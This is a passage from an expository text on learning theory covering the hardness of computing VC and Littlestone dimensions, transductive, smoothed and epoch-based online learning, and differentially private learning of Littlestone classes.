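
If Ldim is hard to compute, no efficient learner can work out its optimal mistake bound in advance, though it might still play well without knowing the bound. Under the same assumption, no optimal adversary can be efficient, because we could build a whole worst-case tree by querying it fewer than |H| times, and so compute Ldim. Limited computing time can also make online learning harder than PAC learning. Avrim Blum showed in 1994 that if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, then some class has an efficient PAC learner but no efficient online learner.

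The table may be too large to write down, so suppose a circuit computes h(x) from descriptions of h and x. Schaefer proved that deciding whether VC is at least d is then complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. The same problem for Ldim is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The complexities differ because VC is at least d if there is a set of d points such that for every labeling there is a matching hypothesis, which takes three alternating quantifiers for any d. Ldim is at least d if there is a point such that for every label there is a next point, and so on for d rounds, so the number of quantifiers grows with d.

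### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so ETH and its randomized version are both false. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem therefore rests on a false assumption. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of ETH may still be true. The new algorithm does not speed up the computation of VC dimension, because the reduction goes from 3-SAT to VC dimension.

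The quasi-polynomial algorithms, the LOGNP results and Schaefer's theorems do not rely on ETH. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's reduction also remains valid, and a weaker hypothesis is enough to draw the same conclusion from it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithm does not contradict it, because its exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

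Suppose an algorithm could approximate VC within a factor of about 2 in time N^((log N)^0.9), which equals 2^((log N)^1.9). On the tables from the reduction, log N is n^(1/2+o(1)), so this algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time about 2^(n^0.95). That would contradict the randomized form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues also state. The randomized form is needed because the reduction is itself randomized. The same calculation works with any constant below 1 in place of 0.9. The quasi-polynomial lower bound for VC therefore holds almost unchanged, since the original theorem already lost a small amount in the exponent.

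Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, proved a stronger result on approximation. Under either of two assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates either dimension within a factor of o(log N). This is the best possible, because both dimensions lie between 1 and log₂|H| for any class with at least two hypotheses, so always answering 1 is off by at most a factor of log₂|H|. One assumption, the randomized Gap-ETH, is stronger than ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes it. The other, the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis, concerns the time needed to detect a large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph, and the refutation of ETH does not contradict it.

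## Which dimension applies when examples are only partly adversarial?

In the standard online game, the adversary picks each point after seeing all the earlier predictions. If the adversary must instead show all the points before the first prediction, or can't concentrate its choices on a small part of the domain, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. If it can change the distribution of the points only a few times, the number of mistakes depends on the epoch dimension, which lies between the VC and Littlestone dimensions.

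### Points shown in advance

In transductive online learning, the adversary chooses a sequence of T points and shows the learner the whole sequence at the start. The learner then predicts the labels one by one, and the adversary reveals each label after the prediction. Some hypothesis in H must agree with all the revealed labels. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour introduced this game in the 1990s to isolate the learner's uncertainty about labels from its uncertainty about points. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule but not which days will be busy, and must decide each day whether to call in extra passport officers.

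They proved that the optimal number of mistakes can grow with T in only three ways:

| Class | Points shown in advance | Standard game |
|---|---|---|
| VC infinite | T | T |
| VC finite, Ldim infinite | order log T | T |
| Ldim finite | at most a constant | Ldim, once T ≥ Ldim |

If VC is infinite, H shatters some set of T points. The adversary lists those points and declares every prediction wrong.

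If VC is finite, the learner can run the halving algorithm on the labelings that H produces on the T points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (eT/VC)^VC of them, so the learner makes at most VC · log₂(eT/VC) mistakes. For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million rounds, that is at most 180 mistakes. The learner needs to know the points in advance because it counts labelings of those points.

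The logarithmic lower bound comes from a binary search whose order of points the adversary can fix beforehand. With seven points and the eight thresholds on them, it lists the points in the order 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. It forces a mistake on point 4. If the label is 1, the cut-off is at most 4, so point 6 must also have label 1, but point 2 can still have either label. If the label is 0, point 2 must have label 0 and point 6 is undetermined. After those three points, exactly one of the last four is still undetermined when its turn comes. The adversary therefore forces three mistakes, as many as in the standard game, though the other four rounds force none. If it listed the points from left to right instead, a learner that predicts 0 until the first label 1, and 1 afterwards, would make at most one mistake.

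On T points, this order forces ⌊log₂(T + 1)⌋ mistakes. Every class with infinite Ldim contains threshold patterns of every length, so the same lower bound applies to all of them. For thresholds on [0, 1] and a million rounds, the best learner makes at most 19 mistakes, not far above the bound of 14.4 for random points.

VC dimension also replaces Littlestone dimension in the agnostic setting. Hanneke and colleagues show that the optimal regret is between order √(VC · T) and order √(VC · T · log(T/VC)).

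Each of these bounds holds uniformly over all sequences. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, study bounds that may depend on the particular infinite sequence. In that setting, with labels 0 and 1, whether the learner's error rate must go to zero depends on whether the class has an infinite VCL tree.

### Between √Ldim and Ldim

If Ldim is a finite d, SOA makes at most d mistakes. Knowing the points in advance can only help, and how much it helps depends on the class. It doesn't help for the class of all labelings of d points, because the adversary can list those points and force a mistake on each. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour found classes for which (2/3)d mistakes are enough, and proved that every class with Ldim d requires at least order √(log d). Hanneke and colleagues raised this lower bound to order log d.

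*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap. It proves that the adversary can force at least order √d mistakes in every class, and that for every d there is a class in which the learner can keep its mistakes to order √d.

The lower bound uses a Littlestone tree of depth d, with one hypothesis for each of its 2^d paths. On each point, if each label has at least a fraction ε of the version space, the adversary declares the prediction wrong. Otherwise it reveals the majority label, even if the learner predicted it. A forced mistake leaves at least a fraction ε of the version space, and any other round leaves at least 1 − ε.

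Suppose that the n points always include the whole path of the hypothesis that survives. The version space then ends with one hypothesis, so after M mistakes

1 ≥ ε^M · (1 − ε)^n · 2^d.

With ε = 1/n, the middle factor is at least 1/4, which gives M ≥ (d − 2)/log₂ n, so shorter sequences give stronger bounds. Listing the whole tree takes 2^d − 1 points, which makes the lower bound less than 1.

A much shorter sequence, of at most d · 2^√d points, is enough to make M at least of order √d. The labels depend on the learner's predictions only in rounds where the adversary forces a mistake. If the adversary forces fewer than √d mistakes, the game can therefore unfold in at most 2^√d ways. Each needs only the d points on one path, so d · 2^√d points cover them all.

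For the upper bound, Chase and colleagues again start from a tree with one hypothesis per path. The path fixes the hypothesis's labels at the d points on it, but its labels at all other points are free. If those are all 0, the adversary can list the tree level by level and force a mistake on every level, because the labels off the path give the learner no new information.

Chase and colleagues instead set each label off the path to 1 at random, with probability 2^(−√d). The learner can still safely predict 0 there, but each of these labels now gives information about the target hypothesis. A label of 1 rules out all but about a fraction 2^(−√d) of the hypotheses, so few remain after about √d such mistakes. A label of 0 rules out very little, but about d · 2^√d of them also leave few hypotheses. Once few hypotheses remain, the halving algorithm makes at most order √d further mistakes.

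The adversary could put points of the target's path near the start, before the learner has gathered this information. The learner therefore tracks which early points could still lie on the path. It predicts so that each mistake on the path removes at least a third of these candidates, which allows only order √d mistakes among the early points. The adversary can show a point before the points above it in the tree, so the learner may not know whether that point is on the path. In that case, it runs two copies of itself, one for each possibility, and combines them as experts.

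A rough calculation shows why √d is the best value for such a class. Suppose the probability of a label 1 off the path is 2^(−k). An adversary that lists d/k leaves can force a mistake on nearly all of them, because each label 1 uses up only k of the d bits that identify the hypothesis. An adversary that lists the top k/2 levels of the tree can force k/2 mistakes on the path, because it can keep all the other labels there at 0. With d = 10,000, an adversary can force about 1,000 mistakes on leaves when k = 10 and about 500 near the root when k = 1,000, but only about 100 on leaves or 50 near the root when k = 100.

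The construction uses about 2^d points. Chase and colleagues leave open whether a number of points polynomial in d would be enough, and whether an efficient learner can achieve the bound.

The learner benefits from seeing the points in advance, not from the adversary's commitment to them. An adversary that fixes the sequence but reveals it one point at a time can still force d mistakes on a deterministic learner, by simulating the standard game beforehand and writing down the points that come up. Against a randomized learner, it can pick a random path through the shattered tree and force d/2 expected mistakes.

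### Adversaries that cannot concentrate

In smoothed online learning, the adversary picks a distribution in each round after seeing all previous rounds, and the next point is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning it gives no region more than 1/σ times that region's probability under a fixed base distribution, such as the uniform one. At σ = 1, the points are independent draws from the base distribution. As σ approaches 0, the adversary gets closer to choosing points freely.

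On the interval [0, 1] with σ = 0.01, the adversary can focus on any 1% of the interval but not on a single point. This stops the binary search for a threshold. After seven halvings, the range of possible thresholds has length 1/128, which is less than 0.01, so the adversary can no longer be sure that the next point lands in it. Each further halving makes the next point half as likely to land in the range.

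For every class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, gave a learner whose regret on agnostic data is at most of order

√(T · d · ln(T/(dσ))) + d · ln(T/(dσ)),

up to doubly logarithmic factors. For some classes, regret of order √(T · d · log(1/(dσ))) is unavoidable. The smoothness therefore matters only through a logarithm. Ignoring constants, a class of VC dimension 1 has a regret of about 4,300 over a million rounds when σ = 0.01, and about 5,300 when σ is a millionth.

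The learner runs Hedge on a finite list of hypotheses. For a class H of VC dimension d and any ε, some list of at most (41/ε)^d hypotheses contains a substitute for every hypothesis in H, meaning the two disagree only in a region of base probability at most ε. The learner's regret against the list is at most of order √(T · d · ln(1/ε)). Its regret against H can be larger, because the best hypothesis in H may disagree with its substitute in some rounds. An unrestricted adversary could place every point in the region where they disagree, but a smoothed adversary can give that region a probability of at most ε/σ, which is tiny if ε is small enough.

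This must hold for all hypotheses in H at once. If the adversary fixes its distributions in advance, the points are independent and a version of the double-sample argument applies. An adaptive adversary can make each distribution depend on the earlier points. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) handled that case with bracketing numbers, which can be infinite even when the VC dimension is finite.

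Haghtalab and colleagues solved the problem by showing that, with high probability, the adversary's points all belong to a larger set of independent points. Suppose the distribution in some round is uniform on a region S of base probability at least σ. This case is enough because every σ-smooth distribution is a mixture of such distributions. The next point can be drawn by taking m independent points from the base distribution and picking one at random from those that land in S. With probability at most (1 − σ)^m, none lands in S, and the next point is drawn directly from S instead. The m points don't depend on the choice of S, so over T rounds there are Tm independent points from the base distribution. If m is large enough, they include all the adversary's points with high probability. With σ = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, 1,146 draws per round make the chance of missing any of the adversary's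 points less than 1%.

Adding points to a sample never reduces the number that land in a region of disagreement, so a bound on this number for Tm independent points is enough. The usual VC argument gives that bound.

### When the learner does not know the base distribution

The learner must know the base distribution to build its list. If it doesn't, the optimal regret is of order √(dT/σ), so σ is no longer inside a logarithm.

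Binary search also shows why this happens. Take thresholds on [0, 1] and let σ = 1/n. The adversary tosses all its coins in advance, which gives a path of n points in a Littlestone tree, and makes the base distribution uniform on these points. Each point has base probability σ, so the adversary may put all its probability on any one of them. It can therefore show the path point by point with noisy labels, as an unrestricted adversary would against a class of Littlestone dimension n, and force regret of at least √(T/(8σ)). A learner that knew the base distribution would know the n points. Thresholds can label them in only n + 1 ways, so its regret would be at most √(½ T ln(n + 1)).

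Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, found a simple learner with regret of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithms, which is within a factor √d of the optimum. The learner doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or T. In each round, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to every past label, written as ±1, and predicts with the hypothesis that best fits the noisy labels, which takes one ERM computation. Without noise, ERM is deterministic, so an adversary can defeat it on agnostic data even when there is only one point. The noise keeps a single label from changing the prediction too predictably.

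### Which restrictions are enough

Smoothness is a stronger condition than learners need to achieve sublinear regret on classes of finite VC dimension. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) consider an adversary that may use any distribution from a given family. The family is generalized smooth if, for some base distribution, regions of small base probability have uniformly small, though not necessarily proportional, probability under every distribution in the family. They prove that the learner can guarantee sublinear regret for every class of finite VC dimension, with a bound that depends on the class only through its VC dimension, exactly when the family is generalized smooth.

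Suppose the adversary must draw each example from a distribution in some family, and there are infinitely many disjoint regions that each have probability at least some fixed ε under a distribution in that family. The regions can be numbered with the rationals, and thresholds on those numbers form a class of VC dimension 1. The adversary can then run a binary search over regions instead of points. On average, at least a fraction ε of its draws land in the region it chose, which forces on the order of εT mistakes over T rounds. Even the weak requirement that the error rate eventually go to zero on realizable data therefore fails for this class.

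A family of allowed distributions that makes some classes unlearnable may still leave a particular H learnable. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe use binary trees whose nodes are regions where two hypotheses in H disagree. Each region must have probability at least ε under some allowed distribution. If H has finite VC dimension and the adversary must fix its distributions in advance, learning is possible exactly when the depth of these trees is bounded for every ε. For half-spaces, it is enough to check the thresholds along each direction.

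Another way to recover VC bounds is to give the learner a simulator. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) allows the points to depend on one another in any way, provided the labeling rule is fixed before the points are drawn. If the rule is in H and the learner can draw enough sequences from the same process, the learner makes at most order VC · log T expected mistakes. On agnostic data this can fail even at VC dimension 1, unless the learner can also ask the simulator to continue a sequence the learner has already seen.

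### A distribution that changes a few times

A smoothed adversary may change the distribution in every round, whereas Aberlé and colleagues allow any distributions but limit the number of changes. The adversary picks one hypothesis in H to label every example and divides the T rounds into at most n epochs. At the start of each epoch, it chooses the epoch's length and distribution based on everything it has seen so far. Within an epoch, the points are independent draws from that distribution.

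The matching dimension is the epoch dimension ED_n(H), defined using epoch trees with n levels. Each node holds a finite, possibly empty list of points and has one child for each labeling of that list. The points in a node can therefore depend on labels from earlier levels, but not on each other's labels. Every path must contain the same total number N of points, and for each path some hypothesis in H must agree with all the labels along it. ED_n(H) is the largest N for which such a tree exists, or infinity if there is no largest.

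When n = 1, the tree is a single list of points, and every labeling of those points must agree with some hypothesis. This is the definition of a shattered set, so ED₁ = VC.

The epoch dimension ED_n equals Ldim when n ≥ Ldim. A Littlestone tree of depth Ldim is an epoch tree with one point per node, and empty lists can fill any remaining levels, so ED_n ≥ Ldim. For every n, we also have ED_n ≤ Ldim, because presenting the points of each list one at a time, as in the proof that VC ≤ Ldim, turns an epoch tree with N points per path into a Littlestone tree of depth N.

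The batch at every node is a shattered set, so ED_n is also at most n · VC. If VC is finite, ED_n is therefore finite for every n, even when Ldim is infinite.

### Values for familiar classes

For thresholds on [0, 1], ED_n = n, because binary search with one question per epoch achieves the upper bound of n · VC = n.

| Class | VC | Ldim | ED_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelings of d points | d | d | d |
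| Thresholds on [0, 1] | 1 | ∞ | n |
| Unions of at most K intervals | 2K | ∞ | 2Kn |
| Half-spaces in k-dimensional space | k + 1 | ∞ | kn + 1 |
| Thresholds on two separate lines | 2 | ∞ | 2n |
| Thresholds and one freely labeled point | 2 | ∞ | n + 1 |

A union of K intervals has 2K endpoints, and the questioner can search for all of them at once by asking one question per endpoint in each epoch. Half-spaces allow k + 1 points in the first epoch but only k in each later one, because the half-spaces that remain after a single label have VC dimension at most k. To get k points in every epoch, the questioner places them on the boundary of a half-space that is still possible. Small shifts and tilts of the boundary produce all 2^k labelings, and a range of half-spaces remains possible after each labeling.

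The last two classes in the table have the same VC and Ldim but different epoch dimensions for every n ≥ 2. Their epoch dimensions can be found by addition. If a class combines every hypothesis on one set of points with every hypothesis on a separate set, its epoch dimension is the sum of the epoch dimensions on the two sets. This holds because the questioner can ask about both sets side by side, and answers about one reveal nothing about the other.

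The same thing happens when Ldim is finite. Four thresholds on each of two lines give a class with VC = 2 and Ldim = 2 + 2 = 4. Eight thresholds on one line plus a freely labeled point also give VC = 2 and Ldim = 3 + 1 = 4. With two epochs, each group of thresholds allows two questions and the free point allows one, so ED₂ is 4 for the first class and 3 for the second. VC and Ldim together don't determine how much damage a single change of distribution can do.

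### Mistake bounds under a shifting distribution

Over T ≥ ED_n rounds, the adversary can force every learner to make at least 0.316 · ED_n expected mistakes, even if it announces each change of distribution. The adversary follows a random path down an epoch tree. In each epoch it draws points uniformly from the list at the current node, for as many rounds as the list has points. On average, at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the points appear, and each new one has a random label that the learner gets wrong half the time. This gives the constant (1 − 1/e)/2 ≈ 0.316, which approaches 1/2 as T grows.

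For the upper bound, Aberlé and colleagues combined SOA with the one-inclusion graph. When a point arrives, their learner computes what the epoch dimension for the remaining epochs would be under each label. If the two values differ, it predicts the label with the larger one, so a mistake lowers the remaining dimension. If both values equal some τ, it predicts using the one-inclusion graph of the labelings that leave a dimension of at least τ.

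If those labelings shatter a set of size a, the adversary can ask about these points now and still have τ questions for later, whatever the answers. So a is at most the current epoch dimension minus τ. In an epoch of m rounds, the learner therefore makes at most 2 + ln m expected mistakes for each unit by which the epoch dimension falls. Summing over the epochs gives at most (2 + ln T) · ED_n expected mistakes.

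This learner needs as input when the distribution changes and how many epochs can follow. Without that information, we can run a copy of the learner for every possible starting round and every possible number of remaining epochs, and combine the copies with a weighting method that can switch quickly between them. The bound then becomes 12(1 + ln T) · ED_n.

For thresholds, no learner can avoid the logarithm in the mistake bound. The adversary draws the cut-off uniformly from [0, 1]. In each epoch, it draws points uniformly from the gap between earlier epochs' points that contains the cut-off. Each epoch therefore repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, and any learner makes at least ½ ln((m + 2)/2) mistakes in expectation over its m rounds. With ten epochs of 100,000 rounds each, the learner makes at least 54 mistakes in expectation, although the epoch dimension is only 10. The upper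 bound for announced changes is 158.

These bounds depend on the labeling rule staying the same. If the rule could change in every epoch, the relevant number would be n · VC. For the class of all labelings of d points, this is nd instead of d, because the learner would have to learn every label again in each epoch. For thresholds, the number is n whether or not the rule changes, because new points inside the remaining gap are as hard for the learner as a new rule.

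## Why does private learning depend on the Littlestone dimension?

A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning from random examples. If the learner must also keep the individual examples private, the Littlestone dimension d must be finite too. Order d log d examples always suffice, and some classes of VC dimension 2 need that many.

### What privacy requires

Suppose each example in a sample comes from one patient. Differential privacy requires that changing any one example barely changes the distribution of the learner's output, so the published predictor says almost nothing about any single patient. Call two samples neighbors if they differ in one example. A randomized learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors S and T and every set E of possible outputs,

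Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(T) ∈ E] + δ.

The condition applies to every sample, including those that no hypothesis in H fits. From here on, ε and δ measure privacy, and the learner's error and failure probability are fixed constants such as 1/10.

Privacy is pure if δ = 0 and approximate if δ is a tiny positive number. Under pure privacy with ε = 0.1, changing one patient's data makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, describe δ as the chance of a catastrophic event in which perhaps all the data leak. For a sample of n patients, δ must be much smaller than 1/n, because an algorithm that publishes one random patient's record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

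Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, who introduced private PAC learning, showed that every finite class has a purely private learner that needs on the order of log|H| examples. The learner can use the exponential mechanism, which gives each hypothesis h a score q(h), the number of examples h labels correctly, and outputs h with probability proportional to the weight e^(εq(h)/2). Changing one example changes every score by at most 1. Each weight and the sum of the weights then change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With 1,024 hypotheses and ε = 1, the chosen hypothesis makes fewer than 20 more mistakes on the sample than the best one, with probability 95%.

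### Pure privacy and the representation dimension

Under pure privacy, an output that is possible on one sample must be possible on every sample of the same size. Any sample of size n can be turned into any other by changing at most n examples, one at a time. Each change lowers the probability of a set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε, so all the changes together lower it by a factor of at most e^(εn).

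A purely private learner's output on real data is accurate with probability at least 1/2, so its output on a dummy sample is accurate for the same target with probability at least ½e^(−εn). A list of about 2.8e^(εn) outputs on the dummy sample therefore contains an accurate hypothesis with probability at least 3/4, even though the list doesn't depend on the real data.

Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer used this to define the representation dimension of H. It is the logarithm of the smallest k for which k hypotheses can be drawn at random, before seeing any data, so that for every target and every distribution, at least one of them has error at most 1/4 with probability at least 3/4. Conversely, a learner can draw such a list and use the exponential mechanism to choose a hypothesis from it. The representation dimension therefore equals, up to constant factors, the number of examples needed to learn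 with pure privacy, and a class is learnable with pure privacy exactly when its representation dimension is finite.

Feldman and Xiao (2014), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, showed that the number of examples needed to learn a class under pure privacy is at least of order Ldim. For half-spaces on points with ten 64-bit coordinates, Ldim is at least 2,880, whereas the VC dimension is 11. But Ldim does not determine the number of examples needed, since for every t some class with Ldim 2 needs at least t examples under pure privacy. Approximate privacy removes this obstacle because the list of possible outputs can then depend on the data.

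### Why an infinite Ldim rules out private learning

Alon and colleagues proved that every approximately private learner for thresholds on n points needs at least order log* n examples. The iterated logarithm log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, before the result is at most 1. It grows slowly (it is 4 for n = 65,536 and 5 for n = 2^65,536), but without limit, so no private learner exists for thresholds on an infinite set.

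The proof must cover learners that output arbitrary functions instead of thresholds. Fix a learner that uses m examples, and consider samples whose lower half has label 0 and whose upper half has label 1. The probability that the learner's output labels a further point x as 1 could depend on the exact positions of x and the sample points. By Ramsey's theorem, however, a large enough set of points contains a big subset on which this probability depends, up to a tiny error, only on the number i of sample points to the left of x. Call this probability p_i.

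An accurate learner must have p_i ≤ 1/3 for some i in the lower half and p_i ≥ 2/3 for some i in the upper half. Between these two indices, the probability must jump by at least order 1/m from some p_(i−1) to p_i. We can choose the sample so that its i-th point has k possible positions between its neighbors. Wherever this point lies, the output labels points just below it 1 with probability p_(i−1) and points just above it 1 with probability p_i.

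The jump reveals the point's position. Running the learner t times on the same sample gives estimates of these probabilities, and a binary search can use them to find the point. About m² log log k runs are enough for the search to succeed with probability 2/3. Moving the point changes only one example, so privacy over t runs implies that, with the point at any fixed position, the search returns each position x with probability at least e^(−εt)(2/3 − tδ). The search returns only one position, so these k probabilities sum to at most 1. For small enough δ, k is therefore at most about 2^(m²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

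Ramsey's theorem guarantees a subset larger than that once n exceeds a tower of exponentials 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height is of order m. A learner with m examples can therefore work only for smaller n, which gives the log* bound.

A class with Littlestone dimension d contains a threshold pattern of length ⌊log₂ d⌋. Learning a threshold pattern of length n privately takes at least order log* n examples, and the extra logarithm lowers log* by only 1. Every class with Littlestone dimension d therefore needs at least order log* d examples to be learned privately, and a class with infinite Littlestone dimension has no private learner.

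### From a finite Ldim to a private learner

The converse relies on a different idea, global stability. In *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, Bun, Livni and Moran (2021) call a learner globally stable if, for every realizable distribution, there is one hypothesis that it outputs with probability at least η over random samples. This condition applies when the whole sample is redrawn, while differential privacy limits the effect of changing one example.

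If the learner is also consistent, the hypothesis h that it outputs with probability at least η must be accurate. If h has error α, it fits n random examples with probability (1 − α)^n. The learner outputs h only when h fits all n examples, so (1 − α)^n ≥ η, and α is at most ln(1/η)/n. With η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.46%.

A private learner can run a globally stable learner on many separate blocks of data and count how often each hypothesis comes up. Changing one example affects only one block, so it changes each count by at most 1. To hide this change, the private learner adds random noise to the counts and keeps only hypotheses with a high noisy count. A hypothesis that came from a single block could reveal that block, but it passes the cut-off with probability below δ. The exponential mechanism then chooses an accurate hypothesis from the short list that remains.

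For a class with Ldim = d, Bun and colleagues built a globally stable learner from an online learner that makes at most d mistakes, such as SOA. On a random sample, SOA makes between 0 and d mistakes, so for some i it makes exactly i mistakes with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

If i = d, SOA's predictor must equal the target everywhere after d mistakes, because an adversary could otherwise force one more mistake. The target is then the frequent output.

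If i = d − 1, the learner runs SOA on two independent samples. If the two predictors often coincide, SOA outputs some predictor frequently, and we are done. Otherwise there is usually a point x where they differ, so one of them is wrong at x. The learner guesses the label of x by a coin toss and feeds the example to the run that disagrees with the guess. If the guess is right, that run has made its d-th mistake and found the target.

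For smaller i, the learner repeats this step, each time combining two runs that already rely on guesses. Each step increases the number of guesses from g to 2g + 1, and the total can reach 2^d − 1. The probability that all of them are right is 1/128 for d = 3, but only about one in two billion for d = 5. The resulting private learner needs a number of examples that is doubly exponential in d. An earlier version of the paper claimed a singly exponential bound, but its argument contained an error.

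Together, the two theorems show that a class is learnable with approximate privacy exactly when it is online learnable. Malliaris and Moran (2022) point out in *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* that global stability is also equivalent to these properties. The theorems also imply that a class with a weakly private learner has a more strongly private one. If a class has a learner with ε = 0.1, error 1/16 and δ a little below 1/n², its Ldim must be finite, so it also has private learners with δ exponentially small in n.

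The equivalence does not cover computing time. *Private PAC Learning May Be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai) shows that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, some class has an efficient online learner but no efficient private one.

### From doubly exponential to nearly linear

*Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2020) reduced the upper bound to order d⁶, up to logarithmic factors, with a learner that always outputs a member of H. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) reduced it to order d⁵ and improved the dependence on the error α from 1/α² to 1/α.

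Both learners split the data into blocks and give each block a "teacher", which keeps the hypotheses that do well on its block. If most teachers have the same SOA predictor, the learner can publish it privately. If two teachers' SOA predictors differ at a point x, and both teachers' classes have dimension d, then one class loses dimension if x has label 0 and the other if x has label 1. Whatever the label of x, the hypotheses common to both classes have dimension below d. Disagreement among teachers therefore lowers the dimension, which can happen at most d times. This requires that every hypothesis a teacher keeps at one stage was within every teacher's error limit at the stage before, so the method tightens the limit slightly at each stage.

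Lyu also adapted the method to online learning, where the learner publishes a complete predictor in every round and must keep every example private. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most order d^9.5 · log T mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, provided the adversary fixes the sequence of examples in advance. The best earlier bound was doubly exponential in d. Without privacy, d mistakes are enough for any T, but some classes force every private learner to make at least order log T mistakes.

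In October 2026, Moran and Yan lowered the bound for random examples to order d log d. Their method is a version of the exponential mechanism whose list of candidates may depend on the sample.

### Choosing a subspace privately

In one example class, each hypothesis gives label 1 to the vectors in a linear subspace of dimension at most d. The VC and Littlestone dimensions of this class are both d. There can be infinitely many such subspaces, so the ordinary exponential mechanism has no finite list to choose from. The natural candidates are the subspaces spanned by subsets of the positive examples.

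Suppose that 999 positive vectors lie on one line through the origin and a single vector u does not. The plane through the line and u contains all 1,000, but publishing it would reveal u, because the plane is not a candidate without u. Moran and Yan therefore add a bonus for small subspaces. In a space of dimension D, they output a candidate V with probability proportional to

exp((ε/2) · [number of positive vectors in V + λ · (D − dim V)]), where λ = 1 + (2/ε) ln(8/δ).

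The candidate's rank is the codimension of V, D − dim V. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 32.8. The line has one dimension less than the plane, so its bonus is worth 32.8 extra vectors. The mechanism outputs the plane with probability about one in eight million. The plane becomes the more likely output only once 33 of its vectors lie off the line.

The same comparison proves privacy in general. If V stops being a candidate when u is removed, the other positive vectors in V span a subspace W of dimension one lower. W is a candidate with or without u, and the bonus makes the weight of V at most δ/8 times the weight of W. Each W corresponds to at most one such V, the span of W and u. The candidates that disappear therefore have a total probability below δ, and the usual argument for the exponential mechanism covers the remaining candidates.

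The bonus can make the mechanism choose a subspace that is too small, but the number of positive examples it misses is limited. With d = 5 and 10,000 positive examples, the chosen subspace misses at most 257 of them with probability 95%. The number of examples needed is of order d and does not depend on D. Kaplan and colleagues had an efficient learner with a bound quadratic in d, whereas Moran and Yan make no claim about computing time.

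For a general class of Littlestone dimension d, a predictor's rank measures how much the hypotheses that agree with it on a few points can still vary elsewhere. A predictor has rank at least r if, for each j from 0 to r, fixing its labels on any d + 1 − j points leaves a version space of Littlestone dimension at least j. Take the class in which each hypothesis gives label 1 to exactly one point of an infinite set. The all-0 predictor lies outside the class but has rank 1, because fixing one 0 rules out only one hypothesis. Each hypothesis in the class has rank 0, because fixing its single 1 determines it. The mechanism therefore predicts 0 everywhere unless enough examples point to one particular hypothesis.

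In general, several disappearing candidates can have the same replacement, and their number can grow by a factor of order d for each unit of rank separating them from it. The bonus needs an extra term of order log d to outweigh them, which gives the log d in the bound. Some classes have VC = Ldim = d and need order d examples even without privacy, so a bound in terms of Ldim alone can improve on d log d by at most a logarithmic factor.

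### The log-star conjecture

The known bounds are far apart when VC is much smaller than Ldim. Every private learner needs at least order VC + log* Ldim examples, while the upper bound is Ldim · log Ldim. The log-star conjecture was that the true number is near the lower end of this range, with some polynomial in VC and log* Ldim always being enough.

Thresholds on 2^d points support the conjecture, since they have Ldim d and can be learned privately with a number of examples polynomial in log* d. Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, proved the same kind of bound for every class of VC dimension 1. These classes resemble thresholds. Shai Ben-David had shown that, after the labels of some points are flipped, the points can be arranged in a tree so that each hypothesis gives label 1 to an initial stretch of one branch. Thresholds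 form a single branch, and the class of single points has one short branch for each point.

Half-spaces also fit the pattern. In d dimensions with L values per coordinate, the known lower bound on the number of samples is of order d + log* L, and *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026) reports that existing learners need more than this by a substantial factor in d. In *Invited Open Problem*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) asked whether private learning is ever much harder than ordinary learning when the class is finite, as it is on any real computer, and noted that there was no evidence that it is.

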